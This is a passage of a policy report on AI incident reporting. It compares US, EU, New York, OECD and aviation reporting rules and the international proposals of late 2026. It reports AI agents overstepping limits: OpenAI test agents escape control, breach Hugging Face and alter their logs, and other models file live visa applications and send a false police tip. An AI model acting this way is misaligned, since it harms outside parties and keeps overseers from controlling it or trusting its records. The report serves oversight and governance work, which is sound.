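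These critics want reports when a model escapes its developer's control. Such escapes are a much smaller class of event than ordinary hacking at AI companies, so the office's warning about covering every cybersecurity incident does not address the critics' request. A clause without an injury requirement could cover escapes and still leave out a stolen laptop or a phishing email.

### Europe, New York and the OECD

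The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes. The breach does not appear to have caused either of the first two, death or serious harm to health and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It might have led to the third, an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, if the agents obtained customers' personal data. It is unclear whether it led to the fourth, serious harm to property or the environment. Hugging Face had to deal with compromised systems and stolen credentials, but the Act does not define how large a loss must be to count as "serious".

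The EU's Code of Practice makes a duty to report more likely. Developers of general-purpose models can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has done so. The code sets different deadlines for a first report, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
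- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations.

Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report afterwards. The code sets a separate deadline for cyberattacks, so it treats them as possible serious incidents even though the Act's definition does not name them.

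The Act excludes research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market, so OpenAI could have argued that its unreleased model was outside the rules. It could not have used that argument for any model already on sale, and the code commits its signatories to tracking and reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities. The notification does not prove that OpenAI had a duty to report, since a company may report as a precaution.

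New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force in July. From January 2027, it will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its amended definition of an incident largely follows California's, so the breach would raise the same doubts in New York. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It covered a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It did not require an injury, so the breach would probably have qualified. The amendments made the two states' incident records easier to compare, but both may now omit this kind of event.

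Under the OECD's definition, the breach is an AI incident if the intrusion counts as harm to property, however small the loss. It would be a "serious" incident, a category modelled on the EU's, only if the harm proved serious. The definition creates no duty to report, so the breach would enter the OECD's monitor through news coverage.

Reporting deadlines differ even when the definitions agree. Suppose a developer establishes on 20 July that its model attacked another company, and the attack is reportable under every set of rules. The developer would have to report to New York by 23 July, to the EU by 25 July and to California by 4 August. A registry that copied these reports could contain two accounts of the attack before California received one.

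All of these periods begin only once the developer knows something, so a developer that detects an incident late can still report it on time. After one of Anthropic's models sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the police criticised a delay of about two months, Hoefer reports. Anthropic could still have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery. A registry should therefore record when an event happened, when the developer detected it and when the developer reported it.

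### The visa applications under the same rules

Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government site instead of on a practice form. This incident tests the rules in a different way because it caused almost no harm.

California's injury clauses do not apply. The deception clause does not apply either, because nothing in the published account suggests that the model tried to mislead Anthropic. New York's amended law should give the same result. The applications also do not count as a serious incident under the EU Act, because they led to none of the four outcomes it lists.

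The OECD would probably class the visa applications as a hazard. *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's news monitor, gives the same label to a conference speech by Li Qiang about the danger of losing control of AI. Anyone counting hazards to find out how often agents exceed their instructions would have to separate events like the visa applications from speeches.

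Only the US federal guidance of October 2026 describes the visa applications well. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines a "control incident" by an agent's significant uninstructed actions rather than by the damage they cause. One of its examples is an agent that initiates unauthorised interactions with external parties. Submitting forms to a government department closely fits that example, although submitting incomplete ones may not count as "significant".

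The Hugging Face breach is a much clearer control incident. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, but only within the test. The definition would not cover the same attack if an adversary had directed the agents, for example by hiding instructions in text they read.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, according to state officials; arguable under the deception clause | No | 15 days after discovery |
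| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably a serious incident | No | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same doubts as in California | No | 72 hours |
| OECD definitions | Incident, probably not serious | Probably a hazard | No duty to report |
| US federal practices | Control incident | Probably a control incident | Voluntary |

No mandatory reporting rule clearly covers both events. A registry built only from mandatory national reports might therefore contain an EU entry for the breach, nothing from California, where OpenAI is based, and no record of the visa applications.

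### The US federal response

The federal government dealt with the July breach mostly in private. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials were developing secret safety measures with AI companies and that lawmakers had criticised the strategy as "ad-hoc". The White House acted more publicly on 29 September, when it announced an executive order and an industry accord. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, noted that the vice president emphasised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

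The administration also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The visa applications prompted its first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the task force did not specify the consequences.

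At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to design a process for reporting incidents to the government. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to finish its work.

The October practices appeared the next day. Johnson (2026) called them the government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments in which developers test AI models, in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The ten practices are voluntary and range from limiting what agents can access to shutting them down and keeping evidence. Under the three that concern reporting, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information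 publicly.

The practices also recommend that developers set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. This would help in cases like the July breach, where Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI recognised its own agents. Another recommendation is that each developer set its own criteria for scoring severity. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two developers could score the same event differently.

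In November the task force changed its approach to enforcement. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cites an unnamed official on a White House meeting on 12 November. Task force officials advised federal agencies to encourage companies to report serious security incidents by limiting their regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. They thought the existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might deter companies from sharing information.

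Officials at the meeting also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Reports from victims could reveal events that developers had missed or kept quiet about, much as an importing country's return to the UN arms register can reveal an export that the seller did not report.

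Michael's process remains unfinished. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says he was still working with companies on standard reporting protocols in mid-November. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the six companies in the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They are to hire outside auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January. The list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) has no deadline for incident reporting, and all the commitments are voluntary.

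The government can also pressure companies by threatening to use export controls and other executive powers, as Michael does in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Such threats may lead companies to file reports, but companies cannot tell from them which events to report or how soon.

Federal standards could become binding through SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but it breaks California law if it fails to meet them. If Michael's process qualified, a voluntary federal scheme could become enforceable against every developer that chose it. Countries could similarly designate an international registry's reporting rules as an alternative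 to their own.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI thinks current rules do not reliably ensure that developers report incidents like the Hugging Face breach, that outsiders investigate them, or that other companies learn from them. It recommends that governments:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
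3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by piloting "safe harbor" arrangements;
7. require developers to plan and carry out fixes, and ensure that the industry shares the lessons.

The recommendation on training and internal use responds most directly to the July breach, which began in a test. It also goes further than some earlier proposals. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would create a mandatory system for national security incidents, but would cover only those that occur after deployment. Agents with access to computer networks can now harm outsiders during a test, so a limit that made sense when most harm came from products on sale no longer fits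 well.

Including near misses would help cover the visa applications, which did little harm but showed that an agent could move from a practice form to a live government system. It would also make the duty to report depend less on luck. If Hugging Face had blocked all the agents' attempts, OpenAI's failure to contain them would have been just as serious, but a definition based on harm would not have covered it.

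An independent investigation would avoid the limits that OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood Research. The two organizations could describe how the agents cooperated, but they had agreed not to judge the company's response. The EU does not require an external investigation, even after a developer reports an incident. An investigator with legal powers could have asked for the records from May, when OpenAI first noticed irregular activity. A registry could record who investigated each event and whether the developer restricted the investigation.

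The recommendations on attribution and data support such investigations. Hugging Face saw the attack days before OpenAI established that its own agents were responsible, so a reliable way to trace agents could have saved time. The faked logs also show why a rule should specify where and how developers keep data, as well as which data they keep, since a log that an agent can edit is poor evidence of what the agent did.

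### Over-reporting

Officials could receive more near-miss reports than they can read. The October practices define a near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk of a control incident. They also advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently. Together, these passages suggest that near misses will be routine at any company that runs many agents.

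Suppose a developer runs ten million agent tasks a month. In 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, the agent tries to exceed its limits and a control stops it. In another five, the agent reaches an outside system. If the developer had to file a full report on each event, officials would receive 1,005 reports a month and could easily overlook the five that mattered most.

A registry could avoid this by asking for a monthly total of blocked attempts, sorted by type, and individual reports on the five escapes. Investigators would examine only the most serious of these. The developer would also report the number of tasks, so that readers could tell whether agents were misbehaving more often or doing more work. To decide which blocked attempts deserve their own report, the registry could use a test that investigators can check against logs, such as whether only one working control remained between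 the agent and an outside system.

Some companies already accept near-miss reporting in principle. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, announced a framework for reporting incidents with AI agents. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that members must include near misses and preserve evidence such as prompts, records of the agents' actions and the credentials involved. This weakens the claim that near-miss reporting is unworkable, although filing candid reports is much harder than announcing a framework.

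### Legal exposure

A candid report can show which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that such a report may be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's attorney general has already announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, and *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described in October how the administration was embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

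One reply is that reporting can also help a company in court. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes the argument that a company that took part in safety monitoring, learned from reported incidents and made improvements has evidence that it acted reasonably. This works only if the company did make the improvements, because otherwise the same records would show that it knew about a fault and didn't fix it.

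GovAI's safe harbours are a more dependable answer, similar in aim to aviation's protections for people who make reports. Their effect would depend on what they protect. If a developer promptly reported that its agents had damaged another company's database, a narrow safe harbour could prevent regulators from using the report to fine the developer, while leaving the victim free to sue using its own records. A broad one could excuse the developer from regulatory penalties for the damage itself, which would weaken the developer's reason to prevent the next attack.

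The task force's November advice seems closer to the broad kind, since it would limit regulatory liability in general. But it is only advice to federal agencies, and on its own it would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, so a company's lawyers might still recommend silence. A 12-month limit adds to the uncertainty, because a lawsuit or investigation can easily last longer.

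### Secrecy

Detailed reports could help attackers by describing weaknesses that a developer has not yet fixed, and they may contain trade secrets. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Because officials consider the Hugging Face breach below the threshold, the first summary could correctly show no incidents for a period that included it.

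Anonymity is also hard to preserve when there are only a few frontier developers. If the office received two reports in a year and one concerned an attack on a website that hosts AI models, most readers could guess the company. To prevent this, the office would have to remove so much detail that other developers would learn little from the summary.

Secrecy can also weaken security. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when companies hide security problems, only the attackers know about them. Other developers need the technical details early so they can check their own test environments for the same weakness. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how they use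 the agreement were unclear.

The October practices treat affected parties, the government and the public as separate audiences, which suggests a better arrangement. After a breach like the one in July, the victim would need to know immediately whose agents were responsible and what they had accessed. Other developers could receive the technical details in confidence. The public could learn the dates, the type of failure and the harm immediately, and the rest after the developer had fixed the weakness.

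Confidential reporting also requires trust in the government body that receives the reports. The October practices provide channels for sharing information with NIST, whose AI centre, CAISSI, helped write the practices. In November, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that CAISSI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A foreign government would have particular reason to worry if it had to rely on American summaries of incidents it could not examine itself.

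## Aviation reporting and who holds the data

Civil aviation has had an international standard for investigating accidents since 1951, and countries send data to a shared database in agreed categories. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them. AI companies and governments have not yet agreed on who should receive such reports.

### How the standard classifies events

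The standard is Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. The current edition, ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), is the thirteenth. It has three classes of event:

- In an accident, someone dies or suffers serious injury, the aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength or performance and would normally need major repair, or the aircraft is missing or out of reach.
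- A serious incident involves circumstances indicating "a high probability of an accident".
- An incident is any other occurrence that affects, or could affect, the safety of operation.

For crewed aircraft, accidents and serious incidents must happen between the time someone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left.

The full definition of an accident is long because it lists exceptions, such as deaths from natural causes, damage confined to one engine, and holes that birds make in the nose cone. These details let investigators settle most cases by examining the aircraft and the injuries.

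Serious incidents are harder to identify. Annex 13 calls for an investigation of a serious incident if the aircraft's maximum mass is above 2,250 kg, but in practice each country decides which events qualify. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) relays a suggestion, based on the number of accident and serious-incident reports ICAO holds, that countries investigate too few serious incidents.

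To help with borderline cases, the annex gives 20 examples of possible serious incidents. They include a takeoff from a taxiway, a cabin fire that the crew put out, and a fuel shortage that leads the pilot to declare an emergency. Some countries treated an earlier version of the list as a checklist, although ICAO had not meant it to be complete and some listed events carry little danger.

In 2020 ICAO therefore added a test with two questions. Could the event credibly have become an accident? If so, how strong were the remaining defences? Investigators ignore any defence that failed. They call the rest "effective" if several would have had to fail together, and "limited" if few or none remained or only luck prevented the accident. An event is a serious incident only if an accident was credible and the defences were limited. The Australian paper works through several cases:

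| Event | Credible accident? | Remaining defences | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft on a collision course; the pilots follow instructions from their collision-avoidance systems | Yes | Probably effective | Incident |
| Two aircraft pass within 100 feet before the controller notices | Yes | Limited | Serious incident |
| A single-engine aircraft loses its engine over a city | Yes | Limited | Serious incident |
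| The same failure over an airfield | Yes | Effective | Incident |
| A twin-engine jet loses one engine while cruising | No, it diverts | Not needed | Incident |

The OECD's experts gave up on judging how close an event had come to causing harm. Aviation investigators assess this by examining the defences that held, which still requires judgment. If a small twin-engine aircraft loses an engine on take-off, for example, how close it came to harm depends partly on the pilot's experience and the land available. But investigators have to name the defences they based their judgment on, so others can check their reasoning.

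The test would adapt well to AI agents. If a filter stops an agent from leaving its test environment and two more working controls remained, the event is an incident. If the agent gets past every control and fails only because a stolen password has expired, the event is a serious incident.

Since 2023, Australian regulations have required operators to report every kind of event on the list, leaving investigators to apply the test. Under the deception clause of California's SB 53, by contrast, the developer has to judge the risk before it knows whether to report. With a list of observable events, the developer would only have to report what happened.

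The definitions have gaps too. In 2013 a fire broke out on a parked, empty Boeing 787 at Heathrow, in a part of the aircraft that typically has no fire detection. *Definition of Accident & Serious Incident* (2023), a position paper from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), points out that this was not an "accident" because nobody had boarded to fly. ICAO therefore did not require an investigation, although the same fire in flight could have been disastrous. The EU creates a similar gap by excluding AI testing before a model reaches the market.

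### When a country departs from the standard

Countries can remain in the system without following every standard. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a country that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard must notify ICAO of how its own practice differs. If the standard has been amended, the country must do this within 60 days of the amendment's adoption. ICAO then informs the other members.

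An AI registry could copy this procedure. A country that left synthetic data out of its compute totals would file a difference, and anyone comparing its figures with the EU's would know why they were lower. But the filing would not supply the missing data, and the procedure depends on countries admitting their differences.

### The shared categories

Classes describe how serious an event was, and occurrence categories describe what happened. ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of government officials and industry leaders, maintain the categories through a joint team. The joint team's members include airlines, manufacturers, pilots' associations, regulators and investigators, and the two organisations each supply a co-chair.

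CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) has 36 categories, including "other" and "unknown", each with a code, a definition and notes on difficult cases. One event can have several codes, so an engine failure followed by a loss of control goes in both categories. Coders don't have to choose between them, as they would in a scheme that allows only one main type of harm. But adding up the categories would count some events more than once, so a database also needs a separate count of events.

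The document's revision history shows how the team changes categories. Bird strikes were coded as "other" until October 2008, when they received their own category. A note suggested that users change the code for old bird strikes from "other" to "bird", which was possible only in databases that had kept a description of each event as well as its code. In 2013 the team created a category for medical emergencies and recorded that some of them had previously counted as cabin safety events, so anyone who sees cabin events fall after that date can find out why.

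Most revisions change the notes but not the list. In 2011 the team added guidance on drones that lose their data link, and in 2017 it extended the fuel category's notes to cover exhausted batteries. Like the arms register's interim advice on drones, such notes show people where to record something new before it has its own category. The aviation team still meets, most recently in February 2026, according to *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section* (Thormodsson, 2026). A separate group of 47 members from 18 countries and five international organisations helps validate the events in ICAO's database.

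The team calls its categories a "target" and does not expect governments to replace existing systems immediately. Australia keeps its own three-level scheme, which broadly follows an ICAO model. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* says a category must be either commonly reported or "uncommon but important", because simple coding greatly improves the quality of the data. Data coded in local categories can still go into an international database if someone maps those categories onto the shared ones, as ICAO did for a set of airspace safety data from Asia and the Pacific. Mapping is easy when a local category fits inside a shared one, but someone has to reread the original reports when it overlaps two.

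After an investigation, the country that carried it out sends ICAO a data report. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* lists the contents: the class of event, its date and place, the aircraft's manufacturer and model, the phase of flight, the category and a code for the type of event.

### Why investigators are separate from regulators

The only purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent future accidents. The country where an accident happened normally investigates it, through a specialised and independent authority. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has no regulatory power. Separating investigators from regulators matters because an investigation may find that a regulator approved a faulty design or failed to enforce a rule. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad. They say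 companies are more willing to cooperate with the board because it is independent and lets outside parties take part.

Governments can still interfere with accident investigations. In March 2026 ICAO reported that some countries had ended investigations early or transferred them to other organisations, so the final safety report was delayed or did not appear. ICAO's concern arose from recent accidents with suspected links to deliberate attacks or sabotage. An amendment to Annex 13 that applies from November 2028 clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. Its guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest could hand the investigation to another country, or invite ICAO or other countries to observe.

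Those last measures are optional, so a government determined to control an investigation can decline them. They would still be useful for AI. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious AI incidents, but other countries may doubt a national investigator's findings about a leading domestic developer. Foreign observers could reassure them without taking over the investigation.

### The reporting system that NASA runs

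On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

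The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA also punishes pilots, and AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the agency's admission that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". NASA, which does not regulate airlines, took over the reports in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA funds the system and offers people who file reports some protection from penalties.

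NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else involved files it online or by post, or an airline forwards it from its own safety programme. NASA stamps it with the date and time.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read it within five working days. If it reveals a hazard, they can send an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation able to fix the problem.
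3. The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record and choose which records need detailed analysis.
4. An analyst codes the chosen records and may telephone the reporter to clarify something.
5. NASA removes all identifying information. It returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and the time stamp, as proof of filing.
6. After a quality check, the coded record enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original report.

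Once NASA has finished processing a report, it no longer has the reporter's name and could not give it to the FAA even if asked. Only the reporter has proof of who filed it.

That proof matters if the FAA learns of a violation in some other way. Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above the assigned altitude and a controller reports it. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

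- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot proves that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she learned or should have learned of it.

This protection goes further than a ban on using the report as evidence, because it removes the penalty for the violation itself. The conditions keep it from excusing reckless or repeated behaviour. An AI safe harbour could likewise waive fines for unintended failures that a developer reports promptly, unless the developer has recently broken the rules.

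The system had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026 and now generally receives over 10,000 a month. It received 8,846 in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots, 1,302 from flight attendants and 266 from air traffic controllers. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the US budget office, puts the cost of the processing contract at about $3 million a year, or about $24 for each of the 126,000 reports NASA expected for the year.

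### Whether reporting makes flying safer

Some benefits of reporting are easy to trace. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings on a taxiway at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge and move a painted warning. Another alert led the FAA to find a discrepancy between two charts. NASA also says its reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activities during critical phases of flight.

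The effect on accidents is much harder to measure, and NASA itself calls the number prevented "unknowable". Flying has become safer for many reasons, including better engines, training and collision-avoidance systems. The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes* gives a global accident rate of 1.32 per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024, but those figures don't show how much reporting contributed. A fair test would compare similar airlines with and without a reporting system, but a nationwide system leaves few airlines without one.

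Wei and Heim cite better statistical evidence from another field, a study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% after states adopted these laws, possibly because companies became more careful. But reporting under these laws is mandatory and backed by the threat of enforcement, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of confidential, voluntary reporting.

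Voluntary reports also cannot be used to measure the rate at which something goes wrong. Monthly reports to the NASA system rose about 22-fold, from about 400 in its early days to 8,841 in 2023, without a matching rise in the danger of flying. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when airlines cut flights during the pandemic.

The public database is also a selection, because analysts decide which reports to process fully. In an older article, InvestigateWest put the share fully processed at only about 20%. If analysts take a special interest in drones one year, the number of drone records can rise even if drone incidents don't become more common.

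A fall in reports can be hard to interpret, as a small programme for charter operators shows. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) recorded 210 reports in January and 146 in June. The foundation listed winter weather, better safety and lower participation as possible causes. The trade publication AIN (2025) considered lower participation more likely, because reports to NASA had stayed high. The foundation later called the decline encouraging in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, but said it would watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

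The totals also depend on which employers forward reports. Airlines were expected to forward 107,100 of NASA's 126,000 aviation reports in 2025, or 85%, so the total could jump when a large airline began forwarding its reports. Totals differ between countries partly because governments classify serious incidents differently and partly because people are more willing to report in some countries than in others.

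Some aviation data are complete enough to estimate rates. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft, partly because at least ten other sources supplement the main one. An analyst can use that capture rate and the number of flights to estimate how often collisions happen. An AI registry would similarly need outside sources to estimate what its own reports miss.

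### Wei and Heim's framework

Wei and Heim (2025) developed seven dimensions for describing any incident reporting system and applied them to US industries as a guide for general-purpose AI. The dimensions make clear how differently two parts of aviation reporting work:

| Dimension | Options | NASA's system | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
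| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments | Aviation workers to a non-regulator | Companies to an investigator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety |
| Level of risk | Hazard, exposed hazard, near miss or harm | Events and hazards short of an accident | Accidents and some serious incidents |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
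| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes identities | Open |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, investigation or penalties | Alerts and a public database | Investigation and a public report |

Aviation needs both mandatory and voluntary reporting, because a mandatory system for accidents would have missed the United crew's narrow escape in 1974 and a voluntary one can't guarantee a report of every crash. The FAA runs at least eight further voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. AI would probably also need at least two channels, a mandatory one for companies and a confidential one for their staff.

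NASA's design may not work as well in other industries. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies had joined by 2022, and some left because they thought it ineffective. NASA expected 4,000 rail reports in 2025, compared with 126,000 from aviation. This is probably partly because rail workers' protections depend on an agreement between their employer and the regulator, whereas pilots can use the aviation system without their airline's approval. A confidential channel for AI engineers should therefore not require their employer's consent.

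Vague or narrow definitions also let companies avoid reporting. When the US road safety regulator was unclear about which documents carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that defects existed or said the defects were unrelated to safety. Some state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data from reporting, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

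Reporting systems are also often fragmented. In cybersecurity, 22 US federal agencies together have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, which makes the data hard to combine. Nuclear power reporting is more orderly. A country generally needs a national reporting system before it can join the International Atomic Energy Agency's, and the national system passes on only the events that others can learn from. An international AI registry with the same rules would receive fewer but better reports, but it would exclude countries that have not yet built a national system.

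### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Aviation is an attractive model for AI, and Singapore is among the governments that have compared the two. Wei and Heim doubt that the FAA's voluntary programmes would transfer easily. AI developers compete on technical details that a useful report might reveal. Unions help run some of the FAA's programmes, but AI workers have almost no unions. If governments copied the FAA's close relationship with airlines, the AI industry could also end up controlling its regulator.

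AI reports also lack the anonymity of pilots' reports, because there are so few frontier developers and thousands of crews flying similar aircraft. Pilots report partly to protect their licences, an incentive that AI engineers don't have because they aren't licensed. The engineers are more likely to fear their employer, so they would need protection from dismissal and from confidentiality agreements.

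AI failures are also harder to reconstruct. Aircraft investigators have flight recorders, wreckage and a manufacturer that knows what each part should do. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, and researchers can only partly trace an answer to its causes inside the model. Wei and Heim note that the field has no agreed methods of investigation. Fixes are less certain because retraining may make a failure rarer without eliminating it.

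AI investigators have the advantage of being able to run the same situation thousands of times and measure how often it goes wrong, if the developer has kept the model, the prompts and the tools. They cannot do this if an agent has altered the logs, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

Deliberate misuse fits the aviation model worst. NASA's system excludes crimes, the FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, and Thormodsson lists accidents caused by cyberattacks among the challenges for investigators. Wei and Heim's definition of an AI incident includes intentional misuse, but a fraudster who clones someone's voice will not report it, so reports would have to come from victims, banks and developers that notice suspicious use. Publishing the details of an attack is also riskier than describing a confusing taxiway, because the details can help others repeat the attack.

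## The international proposals of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, governments made four attempts to share information about AI incidents across borders. Some twenty countries signed a joint call, Singapore proposed a reporting pilot, France hosted a declaration that companies also signed, and US officials planned an incident line with China. The Hugging Face breach in July gave these efforts much of their urgency, but it was not the only case. Chen noted in a Reuters report of 4 September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. None of the four efforts would register training runs.

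### The call of 21 September

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the first effort. There are three requests in the text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
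- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first request is oddly addressed, since only governments can make testing mandatory.

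At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and by late October there were 22. In September the signatories did not include the United States and China, the two countries with the most frontier developers, or Britain, France, Japan and India.

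The leaders defined none of their main terms. A "serious safety incident" could have the same meaning as "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act, or it could include a loss of control that harmed nobody. The capability thresholds are harder to define. For example, the threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If a developer's unreleased model succeeds in three out of ten attempts, somebody has to decide whether three is enough, and the developer has to disclose a model that nobody outside the company has seen. OpenAI's perplexity proposal would supply a number for such a threshold, but it would not provide a neutral party to measure it.

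A threshold for calling a meeting can be looser than one that imposes duties on a company, because an unnecessary meeting does little harm. States could therefore begin with a rough rule, such as meeting whenever two national institutes report that a model has passed an agreed test.

The signatories met online on 28 October. Finland and Norway, the hosts, said afterwards that interested countries would continue discussions at expert level, but gave no timetable.

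### Singapore's pilot

At that meeting Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for incident reporting. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) quotes him as saying that participants would first agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share. They would then explore how to collect and exchange it securely, and decide on a wider framework only after testing what works.

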